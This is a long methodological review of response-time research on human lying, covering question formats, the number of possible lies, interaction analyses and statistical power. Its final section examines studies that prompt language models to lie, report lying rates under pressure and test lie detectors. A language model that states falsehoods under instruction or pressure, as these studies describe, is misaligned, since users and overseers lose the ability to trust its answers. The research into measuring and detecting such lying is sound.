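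In Williams and colleagues' fifth experiment, the barred colour never changed, and people took about 50 milliseconds longer to lie when they had two possible lies instead of one. If a similar gap remained when the barred colour kept changing, the learned swap could not explain it. If the gap disappeared, either the swap might have caused the original gap, or people might need time to reject a newly barred colour, which would slow the trials with one possible lie and hide the extra time needed to choose between two.

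Assigning the lie should not reduce the lie–truth difference to zero, because the liar still has to suppress the truth. *Stop in the name of lies* tested for this suppression in 189 people using *negative priming*, the idea that people who hold back a response on one display should be slower to produce it on the next. The results favour the view that the truth is the dominant response and liars have to block it. The method could be useful here because it tests for suppression directly, rather than inferring it from the time difference that remains once the lie is assigned.

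### False answers with nobody to deceive

People can say false things without deceiving anyone, as actors do, or students who are asked for a wrong answer. If choosing a deliberately wrong answer takes as much extra effort as choosing a lie, that effort has nothing to do with deception.

Williams and colleagues' task is close to this, because their participants spoke to a computer. They argue that any lie requires knowingly producing a falsehood, so their task includes operations that real lying also requires. That is a good reason to study false answers, but it does not show that deceiving someone adds nothing.

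Osman and colleagues (2009), in *Does the truth interfere?*, had participants give correct and incorrect answers in one experiment and truthful and deceptive answers in another. In an experiment described in Williams's thesis, participants read a short description of an event and answered questions about it in two sessions. Some told the truth both times, some lied both times, and the rest switched.

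Deceptive answers took longer, regardless of which instruction came first. People who had lied in both sessions were then faster on the difficult trials of a Stroop task, which required naming the ink colour of a misleading word, than people who had told the truth in both. The Stroop task involves no deception, so lying seems to exercise a more general ability to override a strong response. Osman and colleagues conclude that deceptive and non-deceptive tasks both require overcoming interference, but allow that deception may also involve processes of its own.

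The two experiments differ in more than the presence of deception, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how much time deceiving adds. A tighter version, proposed here, would use the coloured squares and one group of participants. They would be told to name a wrong colour in some blocks and to mislead a partner who cannot see the square in others. Both kinds of block would include trials with one possible false answer and trials with two. If a second false answer added about 70 milliseconds in both, a researcher could stop attributing that delay to deception.

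The partner could also slow lies by making people vary them. A partner will soon notice if someone always says "green" for red, so a good liar has to use different false answers. In a block with no partner, the same person can get into the habit of giving one false answer for each colour. The effective number of lies would then be larger when there is someone to deceive, and lies would be slower even if deception itself added no time. The researcher can check for this by counting how often people give each false answer to each colour in both kinds of block.

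*A truth that's told with bad intent* (2010) suggests another condition. Participants in a face-to-face game lied, told the truth honestly, or told the truth in order to deceive, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. People who tell a deceptive truth intend to mislead but don't have to construct a false answer. Adding this condition to a response-time experiment would show how much the intention to deceive slows responses when the number of possible lies cannot matter.

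### One set of questions in several formats

The designs so far use squares because they are easy to control, but many researchers want to study real questions. To keep the content the same, they can write each question in every format and rotate the formats across participants, so that a question is open for one participant and yes/no for another. Each participant hears each question only once, and everyone answers aloud.

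It helps to have four formats instead of three:

| Format | Possible lies | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| "Is your hair brown?" | 1 | |
| "Is your hair brown or blond?" | 1 | The answer is a colour, not "yes" or "no" |
| "Is your hair brown, black or blond?" | 2 | One more possible lie |
| "What colour is your hair?" | Many | The person has to think of the answers |

The step from two colours to three comes closest to changing only the number of possible lies. The other steps show how much of the usual gap between open and yes/no questions has other causes. The step to a fully open question still increases the number of possible answers while also requiring people to recall the truth and think up a lie, and rotating the questions cannot separate these effects. The longer list also takes longer to hear, so the researcher should vary the position of the true answer.

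The experimenter has to know the true answers in advance to write the lists. A questionnaire given some weeks earlier would provide them, and extra questions on it would make it harder for participants to guess which questions matter. A separate group of similar people should then answer the open versions truthfully while being timed. Their times show how easily people recall each true answer, without giving the main participants practice.

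*Types of deception revealed by individual differences in cognitive abilities* (Morgan, LeSage and Kosslyn, 2009) shows why this preparation is worthwhile. The researchers asked people one-word questions about themselves and about President George W. Bush. An answer counted only if the person had followed the instruction and knew the truth. The researchers excluded seven of the 40 eligible participants because they had too few valid answers in at least one condition.

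The main drawback is noise, because each person gives few answers in each condition. Rotating four formats across lies and truths requires eight versions of the experiment. With 64 questions, the number that Brennan and Hutchison used, each person would give eight answers per condition, compared with about 50 in the colour-naming task, so the study would need many more participants.

Nobody seems to have run this design, although it could settle whether open questions are better for detecting lies. In her thesis, Williams advises using them whenever possible, because her participants were slower when they had a choice of lies. The published article says, more cautiously, that researchers first need to examine how easily people can retrieve the truth.

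### A graded series of possible lies

Experiments with up to four possible lies favour a fixed delay but do not rule out one that grows logarithmically. Testing more possible lies would distinguish the two more clearly. The table extends the predictions to eight possible lies, again assuming that the second possible lie adds 71 milliseconds.

| Possible lies | Fixed delay (ms) | Logarithmic delay (ms) | Linear delay (ms) |
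|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 3 | 71 | 113 | 142 |
| 5 | 71 | 165 | 284 |
| 8 | 71 | 213 | 497 |

With eight possible lies, the fixed and logarithmic predictions differ by 142 milliseconds, which an experiment as precise as Williams and colleagues' fourth should easily detect. The same participants should complete all five conditions and have more than two seconds to answer.

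A task with eight possible lies needs nine colours, and people may not use them all equally. In Williams and colleagues' four-colour block, 29% of lies were "red" and only 18% were "purple". Less common colours would probably be chosen even less often. If participants ignored about half of the nine colours, lie times could level off even though each option that people seriously consider slows their choice. Plotting the delay against both the nominal and the effective number of lies would help to show whether this had happened.

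The digits 1 to 9 could replace colours. They form a fixed set, everyone knows them equally well, and most have one syllable. But people might lie by naming the next number up, without choosing among the possible answers. A pilot should show whether colours or digits produce the more even spread of lies.

Adding truth trials with several correct answers would show whether honest choices follow the same curve. The experimenter could show a patch with two, three or five colours and ask for any one of them, but would have to account for the extra time it takes to look at a busier display.

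### Preparing the lie in advance

Preparing a lie in advance effectively reduces the number of lies to choose from to one, while the question stays just as open. If lies to open questions are slow because people have to choose among possible lies, preparation should remove most of the delay.

Morgan and colleagues compared prepared and unprepared lies in their other experiment. Each of the 34 participants described a real holiday and a real work experience. For one of the two, they also invented an alternative version with an experimenter's help and memorised it the night before the test. They then gave one-word answers to 11 spoken questions about each experience, once falsely and once truthfully. For the experience without an alternative version, they made up lies on the spot.

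| | Lie (ms) | Truth (ms) | Lie–truth difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies made up on the spot | 1,667 | 1,599 | 68 |
| Memorised lies | 1,345 | 1,523 | −178 |

Memorised lies were 178 milliseconds faster than truths, although this difference was not quite significant (p = .08). Unprepared lies were 68 milliseconds slower than truths, which was not significant either. Morgan and colleagues do not report a test of the 246-millisecond gap between these two differences. They mention a 1985 study by Greene and colleagues in which prepared lies were also faster than truths and spontaneous lies took about as long as truths.

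A negative difference can't come from removing the choice alone, because liars would still have to suppress the truth. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the memorised lies came to mind more easily than the truth did. Participants had reviewed their real experiences before the test, but had not rehearsed them as thoroughly as the lies. Because the truth blocks always came after the lie blocks, hearing the questions a second time could also have made truths faster, and tiredness could have made them slower.

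Participants also took tests of attention, memory and reasoning. The scores that predicted the lie–truth difference were not the same for the two kinds of lie, which Morgan and colleagues take as evidence that the two involve different mental processes. If so, preparation changes more than the number of possible answers. But the analysis selected predictors from 18 scores using data from only 34 people, and predictors chosen this way often fail to replicate in a new sample.

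A fairer version, proposed here, would have people prepare truths as well as lies. Someone who has visited several cities could decide in advance which one to name truthfully and which unvisited city to name falsely, and rehearse both equally. They would answer other questions without warning. Some questions would have only one possible lie, so preparation could not help by letting people choose a lie in advance. If preparation speeds up those lies as much as the others, it must be helping in some other way, for example by making the false answer easier to recall.

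### Realism, free decisions and practice

All of these designs gain control by making lying less natural, and the effects they measure may not occur outside the laboratory. Bird (2018) used a more natural task in *The cognitive load of lies*, in which 44 students watched 26 short films and described them to a live interviewer, sometimes falsely. The students took only 33 milliseconds longer to start answering when they lied, even though there are an enormous number of ways to describe a film falsely. One possible reason is that people can start telling a story before working out all of it, in which case the time to the first word leaves out most of the time spent choosing what to say.

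Bird also had the students press a button in response to a signal that appeared every three to five seconds while they planned and told their stories. They were slower to press it when lying, at least in the first half of the experiment. A measure like this may detect effort that continues after a person starts to speak. But nobody can count the possible lies in a story, so the interview is more useful for checking whether a laboratory result matters than for finding its cause.

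*Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes one compromise, the Deceptive Interaction Task, in which people lie to one another in a laboratory. The task measures both how well they lie and how well they detect lies. As another compromise, Morgan and colleagues kept their computerised task but told participants that an observer was watching them by video, and that they would gain or lose four dollars depending on whether their lies convinced him. There was no observer, and everyone received the full payment. A researcher could add the same cover story to the coloured squares task and test whether the effect of choosing changes.

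Letting people decide for themselves when to lie also makes the task more natural, but they may lie mainly when a good lie comes to mind, which would make the recorded lies unusually fast, especially with open questions. Williams and colleagues prevented this by having participants decide before they saw the square, but then the decision could not depend on the question, as it usually does. They also required each person to lie at least ten times and tell the truth at least ten times, and excluded three of their 44 participants for not following that instruction. Only one lie was possible in those experiments, so nobody knows what happens when people choose both whether to lie and which lie to tell.

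Long experiments give precise averages, but they may measure a different kind of lying from a suspect's. Williams and colleagues suggest that someone who repeatedly lies in answer to the same question may come to suppress the truth almost automatically, as if forgetting it. A suspect who faces an unexpected question has had no such practice. Asking many different questions once each would be more realistic but would give noisier results. Researchers who have to repeat stimuli should at least report the early trials separately.

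When lies and truths come in random order, response times include the extra time people need to switch between them. Putting lies and truths in separate blocks avoids most of this delay, but people can then prepare for a whole series of lies, and tiredness or practice may affect one block more than the other. Random order is usually safer for measuring the effect of the number of answers, provided that switches are equally common in every condition.

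## Analysing the results and judging a published study

A study that compares lies and truths in two formats produces four averages. To claim that lying adds more time in one format than in the other, a researcher has to test the interaction between answer type (lie or truth) and format.

If everybody completed all four conditions, the researcher subtracts each person's average truth time from their average lie time in each format. The researcher then subtracts one format's difference from the other's and tests whether the results average zero across people. An analysis of variance gives the same p value for the interaction.

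To find out whether the format matters, a study has to compare the lie–truth difference between formats directly. Separate tests of each format can find that lies are significantly slower with open questions but not with yes/no questions, even when the two differences are similar. Suppose that lies take 60 milliseconds longer than truths in a group answering open questions (standard error 25, p = .02) and 40 milliseconds longer in a group answering yes/no questions (standard error 25, p = .11). Only the first difference is significant, but the gap between the two groups is 20 milliseconds with a standard error of 35 (p = .57), which is no evidence that the formats differ.

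This mistake is common even in leading journals. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles and found 157 that called for a comparison of two effects. Of these, 78 tested the difference and 79 compared significance levels at least once. When the same people took part in every condition, readers can't check the interaction from error bars on a graph, because the bars ignore the correlation between each person's times. They need an interval for the interaction itself.

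### Differences and ratios

Even a significant interaction can depend on the scale. Consider these invented averages:

| | Truth (ms) | Lie (ms) | Difference (ms) | Lie ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 800 | 880 | 80 | 1.10 |
| Open questions | 1,600 | 1,760 | 160 | 1.10 |

The lie–truth difference doubles, but lies take 10% longer than truths in both formats. Many researchers analyse the logarithm of response time to reduce the influence of a few very slow answers. Since log(lie) − log(truth) = log(lie ÷ truth), the difference on that scale is 0.095 for both formats, and the interaction disappears.

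A logarithm removes an interaction only when the ratios are equal, but other transformations can remove other interactions. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) argues that a result matters only for what it reveals about an underlying process, so its meaning depends on how the measure relates to that process. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction *removable* if some transformation that keeps the times in the same order would make it disappear. In the table, lies are slower than truths in both formats, and open questions are slower than yes/no questions for both lies and truths. Any interaction with that pattern is removable.

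An interaction is *nonremovable* if one of the effects reverses, for example if having more possible lies slowed liars but sped up truth-tellers. This is rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in one year of a journal on ageing, and only four were nonremovable.

The colour-naming experiments are a borderline case for whether a transformation can remove the interaction, because a third colour slowed lies but not truths. If the truth times are exactly equal, no transformation can make them differ, so none can remove the interaction. But a non-significant difference does not prove equality. The interval Williams and colleagues report for their third experiment is consistent with truths slowing by up to 25 milliseconds, or about 3%. Even then, a logarithm would not remove the interaction, because lies slowed by 8%.

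In principle, a transformation of the response times could remove the interaction in Walczyk and colleagues' mock crime, since both truths and lies took longer with multiple-response questions. A logarithm would not remove it, because unrehearsed lies took 9% longer than truths with yes/no questions and 38% longer with multiple-response questions. These percentages are calculated from published averages, and an exact test would need the individual response times, but the difference between them is large.

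A logarithm instead strengthens the interaction when the slower format has the smaller lie–truth difference, as in Walczyk's early comparisons of open and yes/no questions, because a smaller difference is an even smaller percentage of a longer time. A transformation can also create an interaction. Lo and Andrews (2015), in *To transform or not to transform*, discuss three word-recognition experiments in which the effects of two sources of difficulty added up in milliseconds but interacted when researchers analysed one divided by the response time.

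Lo and Andrews argue that the theory should determine the scale. Milliseconds suit a theory in which mental steps take time one after another, as in the sum of stages from the first section, while ratios suit a theory in which everything slows down in proportion. *When Data Transformations are Appropriate or Even Necessary* defends transforming response times in some analyses, so the question is still disputed. A researcher should at least choose the scale before seeing the results and report them on both scales.

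The choice affects what the researcher can conclude about the mechanism. In the table, choosing among several lies might add 80 milliseconds, or lying might take 10% longer than telling the truth, whatever the question. The researcher can test this by including yes/no questions whose true answers take as long to recall as those to the open questions. If the lie–truth difference grows just as much for these slow yes/no questions, the number of possible lies cannot be the reason.

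The lie–truth difference may well grow as responses get slower, even when people have no choice of lies. In the first experiment of *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception*, 54 students took a Sheffield Lie Test, in which each question has only one possible lie. The researchers sorted each student's truths and lies from fastest to slowest and calculated the lie–truth difference for each quarter. Among the half of the students with larger differences overall, the difference kept growing as responses got slower. Among the rest, it levelled off after the second quarter, which the researchers attribute to better suppression of the truth. Response-time effects usually grow in this way, so a larger lie–truth difference in a slower format is not good evidence that people were choosing between possible lies.

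Percentages raise the same problem, and here the interaction can change direction. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a mentoring programme that reduces resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff on site and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The effect is larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote staff as a relative reduction (76% against 30%). A researcher who compares error rates or rates of false answers between formats also has to choose between absolute and relative differences.

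Until recently researchers had no statistical test for whether an interaction is removable. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) presents one.

### Larger differences that catch fewer liars

Standardising the lie–truth difference (dividing it by its standard deviation across people, which gives d) can reverse a comparison between formats. For example, if the average difference is 80 milliseconds for yes/no questions, with a standard deviation of 80, d is 1.0. If it is 160 milliseconds for open questions, with a standard deviation of 320, d is 0.5. Lying adds twice as much time with open questions, but d is half as large because the added time varies four times as much between people.

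In the third colour-naming experiment, both the lie–truth difference and d are larger with three colours than with two. The difference is 2.4 times as large, but d rises only from 1.1 to 1.8 because the standard deviation also rises, from about 47 to 73 milliseconds when calculated from the published test statistics.

The number of trials also affects d. Suppose that people's true lie–truth differences have a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, and that each person's response times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. With n lies and n truths per person, the measured differences have a standard deviation of √(60² + 2 × 200²/n). This standard deviation is 72 milliseconds with 50 trials of each kind and 117 with eight. An average difference of 80 milliseconds therefore gives a d of 1.1 with 50 trials and 0.7 with eight, although lying is equally hard in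 both cases. Studies with open questions usually have fewer trials, so their standardised effects tend to look smaller.

Spread matters even more to someone who wants to identify individual liars. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen liar has a higher score than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If both groups' scores follow a normal distribution,

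AUC = Φ((M_L − M_T) / √(SD_L² + SD_T²))

where M and SD are the mean and standard deviation for liars (L) and truth-tellers (T), and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In the invented example, if truth-tellers average zero and vary as much as liars, the yes/no questions have an AUC of 0.76 and the open questions 0.64.

Lukács and Specker (2020), in *Dispersion matters*, found a similar reversal in response-time versions of the Concealed Information Test. In one experiment, liars were slower on the critical item by an average of 71.5 milliseconds, and the AUC was .88. In another, they were slower by only 52.7 milliseconds on average, but the AUC was .97 because scores varied less among both liars and truth-tellers. The first experiment had just 17 liars and 20 truth-tellers, so chance may explain some of the difference.

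Lukács and Specker used simulations to separate the effect of the mean from that of the spread. They gave one method an average of 26.8 milliseconds for liars and the smallest standard deviations from 12 real test designs, and another method an average of 46.8 milliseconds and the largest standard deviations. The method with the lower average had the higher AUC, .858 against .813. With less extreme standard deviations, the method with the higher average had the higher AUC, .847 against .771. They conclude that a significantly higher average usually means better classification, but can badly misrepresent how much better.

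These tests all have one possible lie, so they don't show whether open questions increase the spread. But they show that a study needs truth-tellers as well as liars before anyone can recommend a format for catching liars. In a Concealed Information Test, researchers can often assume that truth-tellers average zero, because the items all look alike to them. (The actual average across the 12 designs was 1.9 milliseconds.) An examiner can't safely assume this when comparing an open question about a crime with one about breakfast.

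Comparing AUCs also takes more people than comparing averages. In one example from Lukács and Specker, it takes 119 liars to detect a 10-millisecond advantage of one method over the other if the same people try both, but 210 liars and 210 truth-tellers to detect the resulting difference in AUC.

### Questions are a sample too

Researchers usually want their conclusions to apply to open and yes/no questions in general, not just to the ones they asked. But if they average each person's response times and then test across people, they treat those questions as the only ones that exist.

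Suppose that the lie–truth difference varies across questions with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and a study has five questions in each format. Even with unlimited participants, the choice of questions alone would give the interaction a standard error of 100 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 63 milliseconds. With 40 questions per format, the standard error would be 22 milliseconds. The mock-crime study had only nine incriminating questions across both formats.

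A *mixed model* allows for this by analysing every response and treating both participants and questions as random samples from larger populations. The model should include variation in the lie–truth difference across participants and questions. If it includes only variation in overall speed, it will usually exaggerate the evidence for an interaction. A mixed model can't make up for having only five questions per format, but it will show how little such a study can establish.

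Ordinary mixed models assume normally distributed errors, so many researchers first take the logarithm of response times. Lo and Andrews recommend generalised mixed models, in which the researcher specifies a skewed distribution for response times and can still test the interaction in milliseconds. A model can also account for how one trial affects the next. *Analyzing reaction times* illustrates this with a large data set.

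Researchers who vary the number of possible lies over several levels should treat each level as a separate category. Entering the number of lies as a numeric variable in a linear model assumes that each extra lie has the same effect, which the colour-naming results make unlikely. *Interacting With Curves* reports that when effects are curved, the usual linear test can find false interactions up to 100% of the time.

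### Speed against accuracy

People can answer more slowly because they are being more careful, and this can enlarge the lie–truth difference even if lying is no harder. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a model of two-choice decisions, the diffusion model, that shows why. A person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough for one of the answers. In a simplified version,

mean time = t₀ + (a/2v) × tanh(av/2σ²)

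where v is the quality of the evidence, a is how much evidence the person demands, σ is the noise (usually set to 0.1), t₀ is the time for everything except deciding, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

If v is 0.3 for truths and 0.2 for lies, lies take 61 milliseconds longer than truths when a is 0.12 and 106 milliseconds longer when a is 0.16. The extra caution also roughly halves the error rate for lies, from 8% to 4%. The model may not apply to open questions, but it shows why readers need error rates for all four conditions. Slower lies with fewer errors suggest caution. In the Sheffield Lie Test described above, students were slower and less accurate when lying (93.4% correct against 95.1%), so caution does not explain their delay.

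Readers should also check the statistics for errors. In their fifth experiment, Williams and colleagues compare 162 errors on lies with 93 on truths when only one lie was possible. They report a chi-squared value of 19.2 with "p > 0.05", but that value corresponds to a p value far below .001. The test also treats every trial as independent, although one careless participant can contribute many errors.

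Time limits need the same scrutiny. The two-second limit in the colour-naming experiments was about three standard deviations above the mean, and Williams and colleagues checked that they lost similar numbers of responses in each condition. In the invented example, where truthful answers to the open questions average 1,600 milliseconds, that limit would remove many ordinary answers, and it would remove more lies than truths. *Analyzing reaction times* recommends excluding as little as possible in advance and then looking for responses the model fits badly.

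### Claiming that the format makes no difference

A non-significant interaction does not show that the lie–truth difference is the same in both formats. To support that claim, the researcher has to decide the smallest interaction that would matter, say 30 milliseconds in either direction. An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out an interaction that large. In the most common version, the 90% confidence interval for the interaction has to lie entirely between −30 and 30 milliseconds.

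In the fourth colour-naming experiment, a third possible lie increased the lie–truth difference by a non-significant 16 milliseconds. The experiment would fail this test with a limit of 30 milliseconds, because its published statistics imply a 90% interval of about −20 to 51 milliseconds. The experiment would pass with a limit of 76 milliseconds, the size of the interaction in the third experiment. With the same variability, the researchers would have needed about 135 participants instead of 32 for an 80% chance of passing at 30 milliseconds if the true interaction were zero.

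In *Testing for Negligible Interaction*, Cribbie, Ragoonanan and Counsell developed equivalence tests for interactions. They recommend a version based on resampling the data, because the alternatives they examined were unreliable when scores were not normally distributed or varied more in some groups than in others. Response times often have both problems. A finding of equivalence also applies only to the scale tested, because if people respond more slowly in one format, equal differences in milliseconds are different percentages of the response time.

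### How many participants an interaction needs

A study large enough to show that lies are slower than truths may be far too small to show that the difference changes with the answer format. If the lie–truth difference averages 80 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 80, about ten people give an 80% chance of detecting it. If a second group answers in another format and averages a difference of 40 milliseconds with the same standard deviation, the same chance of detecting the change takes about 64 people per group. More people are needed because the change is half as large as the original difference and both groups add noise to the estimate.

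It is more efficient for the same people to answer in both formats. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the approximate number of participants is then

n = 7.85 × (SD / interaction)²

where SD is the standard deviation of the interaction across people, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

The third colour-naming experiment provides realistic figures. Its interaction was 76 milliseconds, with F(1,35) = 31.78. The square root of F is t, here 5.64, so the standard error was 76/5.64 = 13.5 milliseconds. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of participants (36) gives a standard deviation of 81 milliseconds.

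Entering 76 and 81 into the formula gives only nine participants. But published effects tend to be overestimates, and real questions may produce a smaller interaction than coloured squares. Planning for half the effect is safer:

n = 7.85 × (81/38)² ≈ 36

A small correction for using a t-test brings this to 38.

This assumes about 50 trials per condition, as in the original experiment. With only eight trials per condition and the same trial-to-trial standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the interaction rises from 81 to about 153 milliseconds, and the study needs about 130 people. If the questions also vary, the researcher should simulate the whole study, because the formula leaves out that source of uncertainty.

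### Checking a finished study

The table below lists problems that readers can often spot in a published article, what each may mean, and what to ask the researchers for.

| Symptom in the article | What it may mean | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Truths are slower in the open format too | The answers are harder to recall, or everything slows in proportion | Truth times for each question; results as differences and as ratios; a matched-truth control |
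| Each format has different questions | The content of the questions causes the result | The same questions rotated through both formats; a mixed model with questions as a random sample |
| The lie–truth difference is significant in one format only | The two formats may not differ | The interaction, with its interval |
| The interaction appears only in milliseconds or only in logarithms | The conclusion depends on the scale | Both analyses, and the theoretical reason for preferring one |
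| The study counts false answers without a chance correction | Wrong guesses look like lies | A separate measure of what people know, and rates corrected for guessing |
| Lies are nearly always the same word | The effective number of lies is close to 1, however open the question | A tally of lies for each person and each true answer |
| Lies are slower but more accurate | People were more careful when lying | Error rates in all four conditions |
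| A time limit removed many responses | The slowest choices are missing | Exclusions by condition, and the results without the limit |
| A larger average difference supports a claim of better lie detection | Greater spread may cancel the advantage | The AUC, from a study that includes truth-tellers |
| A non-significant interaction supports a claim of no effect | The study was too small | An equivalence test, with a reason for its limits |

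## Open and forced-choice tests of lying in language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software either takes the most probable one or draws one at random. Researchers can therefore measure things in a model that they can't measure in a person, including the probability of every answer it could have given. But they still have to decide what counts as a lie, and the number of possible answers affects both that decision and the measurements.

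### Getting a model to lie and scoring its answers

The simplest way to make a language model lie is to instruct it to. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2-70b-chat easy statements about subjects such as cities and chemical elements, and asked whether each was true or false. At the start of the conversation, they told the model either to answer honestly or to lie. They used only statements that a smaller model from the same family had judged correctly with a probability above 85%.

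The researchers counted accuracy significantly above chance as honest and accuracy significantly below chance as dishonest, which is the reasoning used in symptom validity testing. Their most effective instructions to answer honestly produced more than 95% correct answers, and their most effective instructions to lie produced less than 5%.

To get such clean results, Campbell and colleagues had to correct a bias towards the word "False". When the model lied about a true statement, it tended to begin with "False!" When it lied about a false one, it tended to write something like "That's simple! Of course the statement is true", so "True" came several tokens later. They scored only the first token of the reply, so they missed many lies about false statements. They fixed this by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "The statement is definitely", and comparing the probabilities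 of "True" and "False" as the next token.

A bias toward one answer can hide lying or imitate it. A model that always answers "False" gets 50% right if half the statements are true, which looks like guessing. If 70% of the statements are true, it gets 30% right, which looks like lying. Campbell and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting accuracy separately for true and false statements.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used mostly open questions. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. The lies were nearly always plausible. For example, when asked who developed Windows 95, the models named a company other than Microsoft. The effective number of possible lies was therefore much smaller than the number of answers a model could write.

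Their check that a model knows the answer is stricter for open questions than for yes/no questions. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest. On yes/no questions, half of its guesses are correct, so 90% of the questions pass the check, and one in nine of those is a lucky guess. Hardly any guesses pass on open questions.

To detect the lies, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked 48 yes/no questions unrelated to the original one, resetting the conversation after each. Some were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A logistic regression then estimated from the 48 answers whether the model had just lied. Although they trained the detector only on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, it also worked on other models and on lies that arose in simulated sales conversations.

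This design partly avoids the answer-space problem because the detector always receives 48 two-choice answers, however many lies the original question allowed. But the original lie is still in the conversation, and a strange lie may affect the later answers more than a plain "no" does. Running the detector on the same facts in open-ended and two-choice formats would show how large this effect is.

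### When everything except the truth counts as a lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, define lying as a probability:

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

P(truth | lying intent) is the total probability of all correct answers when the prompt gives the model a reason to lie, averaged over questions. The reason can be an explicit instruction or a goal, such as selling a product at any cost. When the prompt gives no reason to lie, the same subtraction gives what they call the probability of *hallucination*, or unintended falsehood.

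The formula works well in a true/false task where the model must choose one of the two words, because the only alternative to the truth is a lie. In an open task, many of the alternatives aren't lies.

Suppose a model instructed to lie gives a definite false answer 40% of the time, the truth 10% of the time, a refusal 30% of the time and a vague answer 20% of the time. P(lying) is 90% because it counts every reply except the truth, although only 40% of the replies state a falsehood. Comparing only the definite answers, as a forced choice would, gives 80%. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia, the reply "a city in the south-east" is true of Canberra but counts as a lie unless it is on the list of correct answers.

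Wrong guesses also count as lies, and they become more common as the number of options grows, as they do with people. Huan and colleagues intend the measure for questions the model can answer, and in one experiment they kept only questions with a hallucination probability below 10%. This filter removes most of the guessing but does not address refusals.

Huan and colleagues recognised the problem when they altered the model's internal workings, because the altered model sometimes refused or wrote gibberish. They scored those experiments with a "liar score" of 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a less convincing one, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth. The average is still ambiguous, since an average of 3 could mean that every reply was gibberish, or that a third were convincing lies and the rest were true. They found that individual scores were typically 9 or 0 where the averages were most extreme,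 but readers would learn more from the share of replies in each category.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) classifies lies, evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs separately. It puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide. It then asks about the same fact without that pressure and treats the model's consistent answer as its belief. A second model converts each answer into a value, and a program compares the two values and counts a mismatch as a lie.

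Among ten models from early 2025 or earlier, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. If every answer that wasn't explicitly honest counted as a lie, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate would therefore be at least 54%, about twice the reported 26.6%. Ren and colleagues' hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic labels 86.4% of the time.

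The benchmark contains two-choice propositions, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and numerical ones, such as what the rate was. A two-choice proposition allows one lie, while a numerical one allows as many as there are plausible numbers. The number of possible answers also affects the check on beliefs, which involves asking the model the same question three times. A model that guessed at random would give the same answer all three times in 25% of cases with two choices, but in 1% with ten equally likely values. Ren and colleagues add two indirect questions for two-choice propositions, which would reduce the 25% to about 6% if those guesses were also independent. A model that consistently leaned towards "yes" could still pass without knowing the answer.

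The overall lying rates combine both kinds of proposition. Separate rates would still not isolate the effect of the number of possible answers, because the two kinds also cover different facts.

### How the answer space enters a model's probabilities

The *surprisal* of an answer is −log₂ of its probability, so an answer with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. Suppose a model told to lie puts 5% of its probability on the truth and divides the other 95% equally among the possible lies. When told to be honest, it puts 95% on the truth and divides the other 5% among the lies.

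| Possible lies | Probability of each lie | Surprisal of a lie (bits) | Surprisal of the truth when honest (bits) | Entropy when lying (bits) | Entropy when honest (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 0.07 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 5.7 | 0.07 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

The model lies equally often in every row, but a detector that flagged any answer with a surprisal above 1 bit would give different results because the number of acceptable answers differs. It would catch every lie in the second and third rows and none in the first. It would also flag many honest answers to "Name a city in France", since those have low probabilities too.

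When some lies are more probable than others, the effective number of lies takes the place of L:

mean surprisal of a lie = log₂(effective number of lies) − log₂ P

where P is the total probability of lying. In the earlier example with one favourite among 100 possible lies, the effective number was 2.2, so the mean surprisal is about 1.2 bits. If all 100 were equally likely, it would be 6.7. The effective number is also more meaningful here than in a pilot study of people, because the probabilities come from one model answering one question and don't mix the habits of different individuals.

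A researcher can remove the effect of the number of possible answers by adding up the probabilities of all the false answers, which gives 95% in every row. This is easy with a list of answers. With an open question, someone has to sort the possible answers into true and false, and the first token may not be enough to do it, since "New York" and "New Orleans" both begin with "New".

In *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) found the pattern in the table when they examined models' internal states. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the logit lens technique converts the state of any layer into probabilities for the next token. They told models to complete unfinished statements, such as one about where the Eiffel Tower is, either truthfully or falsely. They examined the token just before the answer and kept only statements that the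 model could complete both ways.

When the model told the truth, the probability of its answer rose in earlier layers and ended higher than when it lied, and entropy was lower from the middle layers on. The difference was larger for statements about cities and much smaller for a set of trivia statements that the model often got wrong.

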